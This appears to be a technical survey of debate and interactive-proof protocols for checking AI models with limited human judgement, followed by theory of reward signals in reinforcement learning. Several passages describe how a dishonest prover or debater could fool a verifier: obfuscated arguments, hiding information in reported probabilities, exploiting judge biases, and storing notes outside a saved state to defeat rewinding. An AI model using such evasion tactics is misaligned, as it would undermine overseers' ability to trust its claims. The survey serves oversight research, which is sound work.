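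Cross-examination can also save work on shorter tasks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version in which the oracle's answers are partly random, as a person's might be. The provers need only polynomial time, and the verifier makes far fewer queries than the computation does.

The protocols for RE are mainly a curiosity, because no real computer has unlimited memory. Irving points out that even in these protocols, the verifier's work stays below a fixed polynomial in the length of the input, while the provers do unlimited work.

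### How many questions one prover can save

PSPACE includes computations that would take longer than the age of the universe, but developers mostly care about tasks that people could do with enough time, such as reading every clause of a very long contract. One might hope that a single prover could at least save the verifier most of this work.

It can do so for ordinary computations. An interactive argument is an interactive proof that only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power. A verifier can use one to check a computation of t steps in time that grows only as a power of log t.

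Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that this fails when the computation can query a random oracle. For every time limit t, some t-step computation has no interactive argument in which the verifier makes only o(t) queries, meaning a share of t that shrinks towards zero as t grows. The theorem holds even if the verifier can compute for as long as it likes and the prover can send messages of any length. (In reviewing earlier work, Barbara and colleagues print the result of Chang and colleagues the wrong way round, as if PSPACE failed to contain IP. PSPACE contains IP relative to every oracle.)

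Their hard computation is again to determine whether the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose there are a million questions and the verifier can check 1,000 answers. The prover changes one answer, chosen at random, and then runs the honest prover's program as if the changed answer were real. If it were real, this conversation would be an honest one, and the verifier would have to accept at least two thirds of the time. The verifier can detect the change only by checking that answer, and 1,000 checks out of a million include it with a probability of 0.1%. So the verifier accepts the false claim at least 66.5% of the time, although the definition allows at most a third. To meet the definition, it would have to check at least 333,000 answers.

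Restricting the prover's computing power doesn't help, because this cheating prover does hardly more work than an honest one.

Few people need to know whether a count of verdicts is odd. Barbara and colleagues use this question because changing any one verdict changes the answer, whatever the other verdicts are. More natural questions can be just as fragile. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its million clauses are, and exactly one is bad. Checking 1,000 clauses at random finds the bad one with a probability of only 0.1%. The theorem does not rule out one prover being enough for tasks in which a few wrong answers can't change the result.

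An honest opponent removes the difficulty in both examples. In the contract case, Bob points to the bad clause. In the other case, Alice states whether the number of yes answers is odd or even in each half of the list. If Bob disagrees about the total, he must disagree about at least one half, and they repeat the step on that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about one answer, and the judge asks the human that question.

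A single prover can't always shorten a proof either. Suppose the claim is that there is a document of t bits that the human would approve on each of t points. Given the document, the verifier can check the claim with t queries. Barbara and colleagues proved that, relative to a random oracle, the prover can't convince the verifier by sending only o(t) bits, even if the verifier can make any polynomial number of queries.

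Oracles also make it harder to keep data private. Suppose an AI model declares an employee fit to work at heights, and the employer wants proof without seeing the medical records on which a physician's judgement depends. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no protocol can provide such a proof for every computation that queries a random oracle, even if the verifier runs much longer than the computation itself. The verifier can't distinguish a true claim from a false one unless it asks the oracle about the hidden data, which requires knowing the data. A second prover doesn't help. The result also covers debates in which only the honest debater has the records, but it no longer applies if the physician signs each answer cryptographically.

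### Does the limit apply to people?

In cryptography, a random oracle usually stands in for a hash function, which is a public program. Proofs that use the oracle don't always hold for the program. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 2002) constructs signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any real function replaces it.

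Impossibility results may not carry over to real hash functions either. Barbara and colleagues' theorem rules out efficient arguments that can only query the hash function. But a real hash function has code, which one can turn into polynomials like any other formula. Guan and colleagues run experiments with Flock, an existing proof system that efficiently proves large batches of evaluations of the hash function BLAKE3.

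Nobody can do the same with a lawyer. In this respect a person is more like an oracle than a hash function is, so the limit may apply more literally to people.

In another way, though, people are less like random oracles than hash functions are. A lawyer who rejects a clause in one contract will probably reject it in another. The proof compares two worlds that differ in a single answer, and such pairs may not exist if the other answers largely determine that one. A verifier might then notice a lie about one answer without asking for that answer. The argument applies almost unchanged to separate questions that could each have either answer, such as whether each of a million photographs shows a cracked weld.

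An oracle also never makes mistakes, because its answers define what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead study a human verifier who may make mistakes when checking. In one of their examples, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule and rejects it as soon as one check fails. More checks make it harder for a bad schedule to pass, but they also give a good schedule more chances to fail by mistake. If the organiser gets each check right 99% of the time, the bound they prove guarantees only a 37% chance that a good schedule passes 100 checks. Human error therefore limits how far a verifier can compensate for the lack of an opponent by asking more questions.

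A developer might reply that training often uses a reward model instead of people, as with InstructGPT, and that the developer has that model's weights. If we replace the lawyer with a reward model, the task becomes an ordinary computation, and the methods for a single prover work again. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing systems for proving what a neural network computed, including systems for large language models.

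This works, but the prover can now show only that the reward model would approve a contract, not that the lawyer would. If the two agree on 99% of a million clauses, a flawless proof of the reward model's verdicts doesn't reveal which 10,000 are wrong, and asking the lawyer about a thousand random clauses would find only about ten of them.

The prover may also be able to choose clauses on which the reward model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that language models acting as judges tend to favour answers because of their position, their length or because the judge itself wrote them, and a prover could exploit these biases. Someone still has to ask the lawyer whether they would approve the clauses that the prover writes.

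The reply would be stronger if the lawyer's judgement followed a simple mathematical rule. Chen and colleagues construct a single-prover protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, and describe it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. The verifier makes only one query, but at a field element that depends on a random choice and almost never corresponds to a real question. A polynomial reward model could be evaluated there, but the lawyer would again be asked about a contract in which x is 50.

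## Extra assumptions that make efficient checking possible again

The theorem that a single prover can't eliminate most of the verifier's questions applies when one wrong answer changes the result, nobody contradicts the prover, and the verifier can confirm an answer only by asking the human. A protocol that avoids one of these conditions can use far fewer questions, but it needs an extra assumption and may fail if that assumption is false.

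### Debaters with limited time

The original analysis of debate gives both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits them to polynomial time. It models a task as a set of written instructions, some of which require asking a human or another outside source. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the debaters do a feasible amount of work and the judge does much less.

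If the human always answers the same question the same way, the method is simple. Alice follows the instructions and writes out every step, including the answers she expects the human to give. Bob follows the same instructions and points to the first step where he disagrees. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one question to the human.

People are less consistent than this. If someone approves a borderline clause 70% of the time, Alice and Bob can expect different answers without either being wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* sets out the protocol for this case. Alice claims that the instructions lead to "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and the debaters work through the computation one bit at a time:

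1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then asks the human the disputed question many times and rules against Alice if her figure is too far off.

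If Bob never challenges her, the last bit decides the debate. Neither debater can steer the random choice, because the result is random as long as one of the numbers is random.

The judge settles only one step, so the number of questions does not grow with the length of the computation. It grows with the square of K, which limits how much the final probability can change when the probabilities of the human's answers change slightly. The constants in the published formula are so large that even if K is 1, the judge must ask the human the same question at least 19 million times.

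With K = 1, the judge rules against Alice only if her probability is off by at least 1/600. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows how she can use such a margin to pass hidden information. Where the true probability is 50%, she can report 50.1% or 49.9%, and her choice can convey something unrelated to the question under debate. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and doubling the size of the errors roughly quadruples the total. This can happen even when the verdict is correct. As a partial remedy, the paper adds a check for errors that persist over many rounds, but the check gives the judge more work and does not ensure that the transcript carries no hidden information.

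Doubly-efficient debate also needs instructions that both debaters can follow. A model may recognise that a claim is true without having any steps that show why. In 2024 Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed adding a second oracle to the one for human judgement, to represent this machine intuition. To convince a judge who does not share the intuition, Alice has to break her claim into smaller claims until the judge can assess one directly.

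### When Bob can't find the flaw

Beth Barnes described a serious problem with such arguments in 2020. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw its opponent cannot feasibly find.

For example, let f be a one-way permutation on 100-bit strings. Alice picks a random string y and claims that f maps no string to it. Bob knows this is false, because a permutation maps exactly one string to y. Alice argues that no string beginning with 0 maps to y, and that no string beginning with 1 does either. One of these claims must be false, and Bob must choose which to examine. Alice then splits that claim the same way. After 100 rounds a single string is left, and the judge applies f to it. Bob wins only if this string maps to y, so winning reliably would require inverting f. If he guesses, his chance of winning is about one in 10³⁰.

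Questioning Alice would not help Bob, because she picked y at random and doesn't know where the flaw is either.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras design a debate in which Alice's ignorance of the flaw helps Bob. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob has set too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she has no idea where the flaw is, she can't show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong.

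This works only if small errors in Bob's probabilities don't matter much. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires a million claims to be true, and Bob treats them as independent. If he gives each a probability of 99.9999%, the conclusion has a probability of 37%. If he gives each 99.99999%, it has a probability of 90%. No judge could tell which estimate is better, yet the choice decides the debate. The protocol therefore requires a stability condition, under which slightly different probabilities for the smaller claims lead to nearly the same conclusion.

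Basing an argument on several independent pieces of evidence can make it stable. But evidence that looks independent may come from a single source, and AISI lists telling the two apart as an open problem. It also points out that most real computations have at least one unstable step, such as interpreting the question correctly. The theorems assume that everyone already knows the right answer at those steps. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the proof that a good estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm.

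### Arguments that are not too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can either pick one to debate further or show that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on individual claims. If he shows this, Alice loses.

Suppose a statistical assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Without knowing where the flaws are, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. After 11 independent picks, his chance of having found one is over 95%. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim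 is enough to change the conclusion, and a random pick finds it only 2% of the time. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors.

Li and colleagues measure this with the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob chooses the probability of picking each claim so that every set of errors that could change the conclusion has a total probability of at least 1/ρ, and ρ is the smallest number for which he can do this. It is about 4 when Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her, and q when a conclusion requires all q claims to be true.

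When the debate goes through d levels of claims, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this lower bound is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates are enough to catch Alice with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 9.5 billion claims.

The rule also blocks the argument about the one-way permutation, as long as the number of levels is limited. To get from 2¹⁰⁰ strings to one in only five levels, Alice would have to split each claim into about a million parts that must all be true, and Bob would immediately object to that.

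In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. But the new protocol rejects some true claims. A valid proof with a thousand necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000 if Alice presents the steps as separate claims. If she can't find a less sensitive argument, she loses even though she is right.

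Li and colleagues prove that no protocol limited to querying human judgement can do much better. If the best way to split up a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a false claim with reasonable probability takes at least on the order of ρᵈ queries. As with a black-box separation, the bound doesn't cover methods that use known structure in human judgement. Li and colleagues conclude that debate needs such structure to handle a wider class of problems.

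### Checking a random sample

Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. We do not need Bob to check a robust computation.

For example, suppose a pipeline passes inspection if an expert would approve at least 95% of a million photographs of its welds. Suppose also that the expert would approve only 94%, but the prover claims that the pipeline passes. The prover then has to misreport at least 10,000 answers, or 1% of the total. Each random check therefore has at least a 1% chance of finding a false answer, and 300 checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

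The verifier could also ignore the prover and estimate the approval rate from a random sample, but it would need about 6,000 photographs to tell 94% from 95% with the same confidence. The prover's list of answers saves work because a single mismatch is enough to reject the claim.

The protocol has to stop the prover from changing its list once it knows which answers the verifier will check. In the most efficient version, it works like this:

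1. The prover carries out the computation and lists every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short hash of the list, constructed so that it can later reveal any entry and prove that the entry was there.
2. The prover gives a short proof that the list is consistent, meaning that these answers lead to these questions and to the claimed result.
3. The verifier names some random entries. The prover reveals them, and the verifier asks the human the same questions. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

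The number of questions is proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. The hash function must be collision-resistant, because a prover that could find two lists with the same hash could switch between them.

An honest prover can fail this test too. If an AI model predicts the expert's answers and is wrong about one photograph in a thousand, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks.

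### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Chen and colleagues also give a version without a hash, which is secure even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The prover can make up entries as the verifier asks for them, but this doesn't compromise security if the input alone determines all the questions. An ordinary interactive proof can show that entry 5,000, for example, contains the right question, and the verifier can check the answer by asking the expert.

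The difficulty comes from adaptive queries, which depend on earlier answers. For example, the expert's verdicts on the first million photographs might decide which welds need a close-up. To check that a close-up is of the right weld, the verifier would have to know the verdicts that led to it, and there may be too many to check. It could accept a proof that tolerates a few wrong verdicts, but changing a single verdict might change the whole list of close-ups, even though the final result is robust. The prover could therefore use different small sets of errors to justify different lists of close-ups, depending on what the verifier asks.

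To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the prover send a checksum of each round's list at the start. If a list of numbers may contain at most one wrong entry, two checksums are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. Two different lists with at most one error each differ from each other in at most two places. For their first sums to match, the two differences must cancel, but then they can't cancel in the second sum, where they are multiplied by different positions. So at most one such list matches the checksums, and the prover has to stick to it.

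More errors require longer checksums. A list of a million entries with up to 10,000 errors needs a checksum of 20,000 numbers. The verifier also needs more questions, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Rewinding the prover

A developer can hold an AI model to its list more simply, because the developer controls the machine the model runs on. Guan and colleagues let the verifier save the model's state just after the model has fixed its list and return to that state later. The verifier asks for entry 5,000, restores the saved state, and asks for entry 70,000. The restored state contains no record of the first request, so the model's answer to the second can't depend on the first.

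If the saved state includes the source of the model's random choices, the model always gives the same answer to the same request. Its possible answers then form a complete, fixed list, even though nobody has written it down. The prover needs no hash, so the protocol does not depend on cryptographic assumptions that might turn out to be false.

The model must not be able to store anything outside the saved state. Otherwise, it could write a note to a file or a website before the verifier restores the saved state, then read the note afterwards and adapt its answers.

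In Guan and colleagues' first experiment, the oracle was a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image, with 59.4% accuracy. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and tested whether most of its guesses were a given digit. The verifier needed about 76 queries, whether the computation made 256 or 67 million (2²⁶). In a typical case, changing the result required changing over 30% of the guesses, so each check had at least a 30% chance of exposing a false claim. The whole protocol would accept a false claim less than once in a trillion attempts.

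The savings in time were smaller. The verifier was faster than direct computation only above about seven million guesses, and at 67 million it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. These figures understate the benefit when the oracle is slow or expensive, because the experiment looked up the classifier's guesses in a table.

The experiment tests how much work the protocol takes, but not whether it is needed. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the computation was correct and fairly robust. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, from about as many random guesses. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier ones, and the experiment included neither.

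The second experiment had no oracle. Guan and colleagues took Flock, the existing system for proving evaluations of a hash function, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest task. It saved time by not hashing its lists and by computing parts of them only when the verifier asked. It could also use a lower security level, because a cheating prover gets only one attempt each time the verifier runs the protocol, whereas in Flock it could keep trying in private until it found a false proof that worked. The experiment does not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, but restoring a large AI model means copying its state each time.

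### Shared mistakes and decisive answers

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't worth much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing the question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Majority voting works well when people's mistakes are independent. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of 15 people is wrong only about once in 30,000 questions. But AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time. If a certain kind of lighting makes cracked welds look sound to everyone, all 15 people will approve the same photographs.

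Random checks don't reveal such mistakes, because they compare the prover's list with what people say. Suppose everyone wrongly approves 3% of the welds, and the prover reports their verdicts accurately. All 300 checks will match, but if the computation tolerates only 1% of wrong answers, its result may be wrong. A prover that also took the photographs could choose lighting that causes these mistakes.

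Majority votes do not help with decisive answers either, such as the verdict on the one bad clause in a million-clause contract. If 15 people judge each clause, a lying prover has to change at most 15 of 15 million answers, still only one in a million, so random checks would almost certainly miss the lie. Repeating each question protects against careless judges but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Such a task would need a different kind of redundancy, in which a lie about one clause leads to contradictions in many other answers. AISI asks whether methods from error correction could achieve something similar for arguments in ordinary language.

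Chen and colleagues' protocol for low-degree polynomials handles decisive answers without redundancy. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for its questions and F for the answers, so that G(1) is the first question and F(1) is its answer. The prover also proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks a random number u and makes one oracle query to check that F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If any answer is wrong, F differs from the polynomial that gives the correct answers, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points. For a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than about 100 million points, out of more than 10³⁸ if the verifier picks a 128-bit number. One query is therefore enough to catch even a single wrong answer. This works for any database if someone can calculate the polynomial's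 values between the real entries, but not for a lawyer's judgement.

### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues have the human sign each answer cryptographically. This gets around their own result about private data, such as the employee's medical records.

The proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. In one example, each of the 2ᵐ rows is a molecule, each of the m columns is a laboratory test, and 0 means that the molecule passes. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes every test, but wants to keep its structure secret. The table contains no such molecule about 37% of the time. When one exists, the verifier has almost no chance of finding it without the prover's help.

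Suppose the table has no such molecule. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that it contains only zeros, and otherwise behaves like an honest prover. Unless the verifier tests that row's molecule, it sees exactly what it would see in an honest conversation about a table in which the row really is all zeros. The verifier has to reject the claim in the first case and accept it in the second, so it must usually test the molecule. It can do that only if it knows the molecule's structure, so the conversation must have revealed the secret.

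A debate has the same problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only Alice knows it, we can treat Bob and the judge as one verifier, and the same argument shows that together they must learn the secret. Robustness does not solve this either, because a random check might send the secret molecule to the laboratory.

A signature lets the verifier confirm an answer without asking the laboratory. The laboratory signs each question together with its answer, and anyone can check the signature with the laboratory's public key. Sending the verifier the full signed record would reveal the molecule, so the prover instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a record in which every signature is valid and the answers support the claim. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation with public code, so standard zero-knowledge methods apply, and these require only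 collision-resistant hash functions.

The protocol also works when nothing is secret. It doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust computation, and the verifier asks the human no questions. However, the prover needs a signed answer to every question in the computation. In the other protocols, an AI model can predict most of a lawyer's answers, and the lawyer confirms only a few. With signatures, the lawyer has to judge all million clauses, so this protocol suits databases and automated laboratories better than people.

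The verifier also has to trust whoever signs the answers. If the signing key leaks, the prover can forge answers. A signature shows who gave an answer but not whether the answer is right, so signing doesn't remove mistakes that judges share.

| Protocol | Main assumption | Verifier's queries | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | One debater is truthful and can find the flaw | At most 1 | Collusion, or an obfuscated argument |
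| Doubly-efficient debate | Both debaters can follow written instructions for the task | At most 1 if answers are consistent, otherwise a number that depends on K | A task that nobody can write instructions for |
| Prover-estimator debate | The argument is stable, and the estimator has more computing power than the prover | Few | Unstable steps whose answers are not common knowledge |
| Debate with limited sensitivity | The claim has an argument with low ρ at each of d levels | About ρᵈ | A true claim that has only sensitive arguments |
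| Random checks with a hash | A false result needs a fraction ε of wrong answers, and the hash is collision-resistant | About 1/ε | One decisive answer, or a hash collision |
| Random checks with checksums | A false result needs a fraction ε of wrong answers | About 1/ε for each round of questions | One decisive answer |
| Random checks with rewinding | A false result needs a fraction ε of wrong answers, and the verifier can fully restore the prover | About 1/ε | One decisive answer, or memory outside the saved state |
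| Low-degree oracle | The answers follow a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query anywhere | 1 | An oracle that answers only real questions |
| Signed answers | The signer is honest and keeps the key secret | None, but the prover needs every answer signed | A leaked key or a dishonest signer |

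## Which feedback signals can replace which in reinforcement learning

The protocols in the previous section check one claim at a time. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. At each of H steps, the model sees a state and chooses an action. A complete run is called a trajectory, and a rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

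One signal can replace another if a learner that receives it earns nearly as much reward as a learner that receives the other, with at most polynomially more data. Some replacements are trivial. Adding up the per-step rewards gives the outcome reward, and comparing the outcome rewards of two trajectories shows which is better. Replacing a stronger signal with a weaker one is harder, but it matters because weaker signals are usually cheaper to collect. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a compliance assistant reasons through 12 legal steps, so per-step supervision takes 12 labels and outcome supervision takes one.

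### A lock with 30 switches

Suppose a lock has 30 switches, each of which goes left or right, and one secret combination opens it. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. How long it takes to find the right one depends on the feedback:

- If the lock only opens or stays shut, the learner has to try one combination after another, about half a billion on average.
- If it displays the number of correct switches, 31 attempts are enough. The learner starts with every switch on the left, then moves one switch at a time and sees whether the number rises or falls. After 30 attempts it can work out the whole combination.
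- If a light shows whether each switch is correct, the second attempt succeeds.

The first two signals are both outcome rewards, since each gives one number per attempt. But only the second is the sum of the scores for the individual switches. The lights provide information that an all-or-nothing reward doesn't contain. The theorems below make a fairer comparison, between per-step rewards and their exact sum.

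### When totals are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that total rewards are nearly as good as per-step rewards when the learner works from stored data with good coverage. The coverage measure C compares a policy π that the learner might want to use with the policy that collected the data. At each step, each policy has some probability of reaching a given state and taking a given action. C is the largest ratio of π's probability to the data-collecting policy's, over all steps, states and actions.

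Suppose someone recorded attempts at the lock by setting each switch with a coin flip, and the reward is the number of correct switches. The policy that always sets the right combination gets each switch right with probability 1, and coin flips do so with probability 1/2, so the ratio C is 2. Comparing whole trajectories instead would give a ratio of 2³⁰, because coin flips produce the full combination only about once in a billion attempts. Earlier analyses of outcome rewards often depended on this much larger ratio.

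To convert the data, the learner first splits it in half. On the first half, it looks for per-step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. It uses these to fill in the missing per-step rewards in the second half, then runs any existing algorithm that needs per-step rewards.

Suppose there are n trajectories and a finite set of candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of a policy's average total reward is then wrong by at most a constant times

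H^(3/2) · √(C · log(number of candidates/δ) / n).

The required amount of data therefore grows with H³C. For the lock, that is 30³ × 2 = 54,000, compared with a billion if the bound depended on whole trajectories. (Both figures leave out the same factors for accuracy and the number of candidates.)

It is surprising that this works, because the fitted rewards can be wrong at individual steps and still add up to the right total. For example, one step's reward might be 0.2 too high and another's 0.2 too low. A new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

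The key lemma shows that this can't happen often. Let f be the total error on a trajectory. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the average of f² under the new policy is at most H³C times its average under the data-collecting policy.

The proof uses the fact that what happens after a state does not depend on how the learner got there. Suppose trajectories reach some state with an accumulated error of +1 half the time and −1 the other half. For the total to be right, the remaining steps would have to contribute −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. But they don't depend on which case it was, so the total would be off by 1 or more at least half the time. So if the totals are nearly always right, the accumulated error at each frequently visited state must be almost the same every time. The error at any one step is then the difference between the values at two neighbouring states, and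 these differences cancel along any trajectory. States that break this rule must be rare in the data, and the new policy reaches them at most C times as often.

The result is weaker for language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its state is the entire text so far. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so covering every state means covering every trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the lock's state included all the earlier switches, C would be 2³⁰ again. The theorem is more useful in settings such as robotics, where different movements can bring an arm to the same position.

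### Making per-step rewards by restarting

If the learner can restart from the middle of a trajectory, it can create a per-step signal from outcomes. It takes an action, lets a reference policy finish the run many times, and averages the results. This average estimates the action's Q-value under the reference policy, and several methods for training language models use such estimates as per-step rewards.

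Jia and colleagues proved that using Q-values as rewards can produce a bad policy. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 immediately and option B gives a reward of 0.9 one step later. A learner rewarded with Q-values gets 0.9 for choosing B and another 0.9 at the next step, when the actual reward arrives. Its total is 1.8 for B and 1 for A, so it chooses B even though A is better.

The remedy is to subtract the reward the reference policy would have received from the same state, which gives the advantage. If the reference policy chooses A, then B has an advantage of −0.1 at the first step and 0 at the second, so A is preferred. On average, the advantages along a trajectory add up to the new policy's total reward minus the reference policy's. The policy that maximises this sum therefore also maximises the original reward, whatever the reference policy is.

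### When totals are not enough

A learner that collects its own data has to find good trajectories before it can learn from them. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give a two-step problem in which a learner needs exponentially more attempts if it receives only the total reward for each attempt than if it receives a reward for each step.

The learner first picks one of many directions in d-dimensional space, one of which is the secret target. The overlap between the chosen direction and the target is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. No two different available directions overlap by more than 2/3. The first reward rises with the overlap and the second falls by the same amount, except that picking the target earns a bonus.

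| Overlap with the target | Average reward at step 1 | Average reward at step 2 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 1 (the target) | 7/9 | 0 | 7/9 |

With per-step rewards, each attempt shows roughly how close the learner came, and the number of attempts needed grows with about d², where d is the number of dimensions. With totals, every wrong direction looks the same, so the learner has to try them one after another. The number of directions can grow exponentially with d, and 100 dimensions have room for more than 600 million.

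The rewards have a simple mathematical form, which the learner may know in advance. Many efficient algorithms rely on such a form, and this example shows that their guarantees can fail when the learner sees only the total. The example is artificial, since the second step has to cancel the first exactly. But the theorem needs no unproved assumption about computation, because the totals from wrong directions contain no clue about where the target is.

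Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that succeeds with outcome rewards when the problem has low coverability, meaning that a single distribution over states and actions covers everything any candidate policy would do. The number of trajectories needed grows with coverability × H³/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss of reward. In the problem with the secret target, coverability is at least the number of directions, because each direction needs its own share of the distribution.

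The algorithm fits the reward model and the plan together. A learner that fits the reward model first can get stuck. In a small example, the true reward is 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2 at the second step. A rival model assigns 0 to the first step, then 0.38 to action 1 or 0.39 to action 2. Both models predict a total of 0.39 for action 2, so a learner that has tried only action 2 can't tell them apart. If it settles on the rival model, it will keep choosing action 2 and never discover that action 1 gives a total of 0.40. The algorithm avoids this by favouring whichever plausible model predicts the most reward, which leads it to try action 1.

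### Turning comparisons into rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often starts from comparisons between two responses. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to place an interface between the rater and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithm asks for rewards as usual, and the interface works them out from comparisons:

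1. It picks one trajectory at random as a fixed reference, and keeps a set of reward functions that could still be correct.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the remaining functions nearly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference. If they do, it returns that answer without asking the rater.
3. Otherwise, it asks the rater to compare the two trajectories many times and converts the percentage of wins into a difference in reward. It then discards the functions that do not fit.

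The conversion needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Under the popular Bradley–Terry model, if a trajectory's reward is one unit higher than the reference's, the rater prefers it about 73% of the time. So if the rater prefers the new trajectory in 73% of comparisons, the interface returns a reward of 1.

A learner that gets comparisons instead of real rewards needs no more trajectories, provided its algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how many trajectories the algorithm generates.

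Wang and colleagues assume quite a lot about the rater:

- A reward function lies behind the rater's choices, and it belongs to a class that the learner knows.
- The chance of preferring one trajectory depends only on the difference in reward, and the learner knows the rule.
- A larger difference always makes the better trajectory noticeably more likely to win.
- Repeated comparisons give independent answers.

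If the rule is unknown or the choices do not reflect the size of the difference, the best policy can be impossible to identify. The last assumption is also doubtful for people, who may remember their previous answer or repeat the same mistake.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the conversion can require a great many comparisons. Suppose raters compare attempts at the lock, and the reward is the number of correct switches. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an attempt with ten more correct switches than its rival loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one with eleven more loses about once in 60,000, so it takes many comparisons to tell a lead of ten from a lead of eleven. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest amount by which an extra unit of reward changes the win rate. For rewards from 0 to 30, 1/α² is about 10²⁶. Jia and colleagues get a similar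 exponential factor for stored comparisons and attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model.

A learner that chooses what to compare can sometimes avoid this problem. It can show the rater two attempts that differ in a single switch, and the rater will pick the better one 73% of the time. If the learner makes 75 comparisons for each of the 30 switches, or 2,250 in total, and goes with the majority each time, it has at least a 99% chance of getting every switch right. But if raters care only about whether the lock opens, they have no reason to prefer one failed attempt to another, and comparisons are no more useful than the all-or-nothing reward.

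Some preferences don't come from any reward function. A rater might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In this example, it picks each option a third of the time. They find such policies by turning the problem into a game between two reinforcement learners.

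### Why good predictions may not be enough

Supervised learning predicts labels from labelled examples. Reinforcement-learning algorithms often use it, for instance to predict the reward that will follow a given state. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) shows that a learner with a tool that solved every such prediction problem might still be unable to explore efficiently.

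In this setting, the world has only a few hidden states, but the learner sees a complicated observation, such as a camera image. Each observation comes from exactly one hidden state, and the learner does not know how to tell which. In the prediction task, called regression, the learner gives the tool observations with labels whose probability depends only on the hidden state, and the tool returns a program that predicts the labels of new observations.

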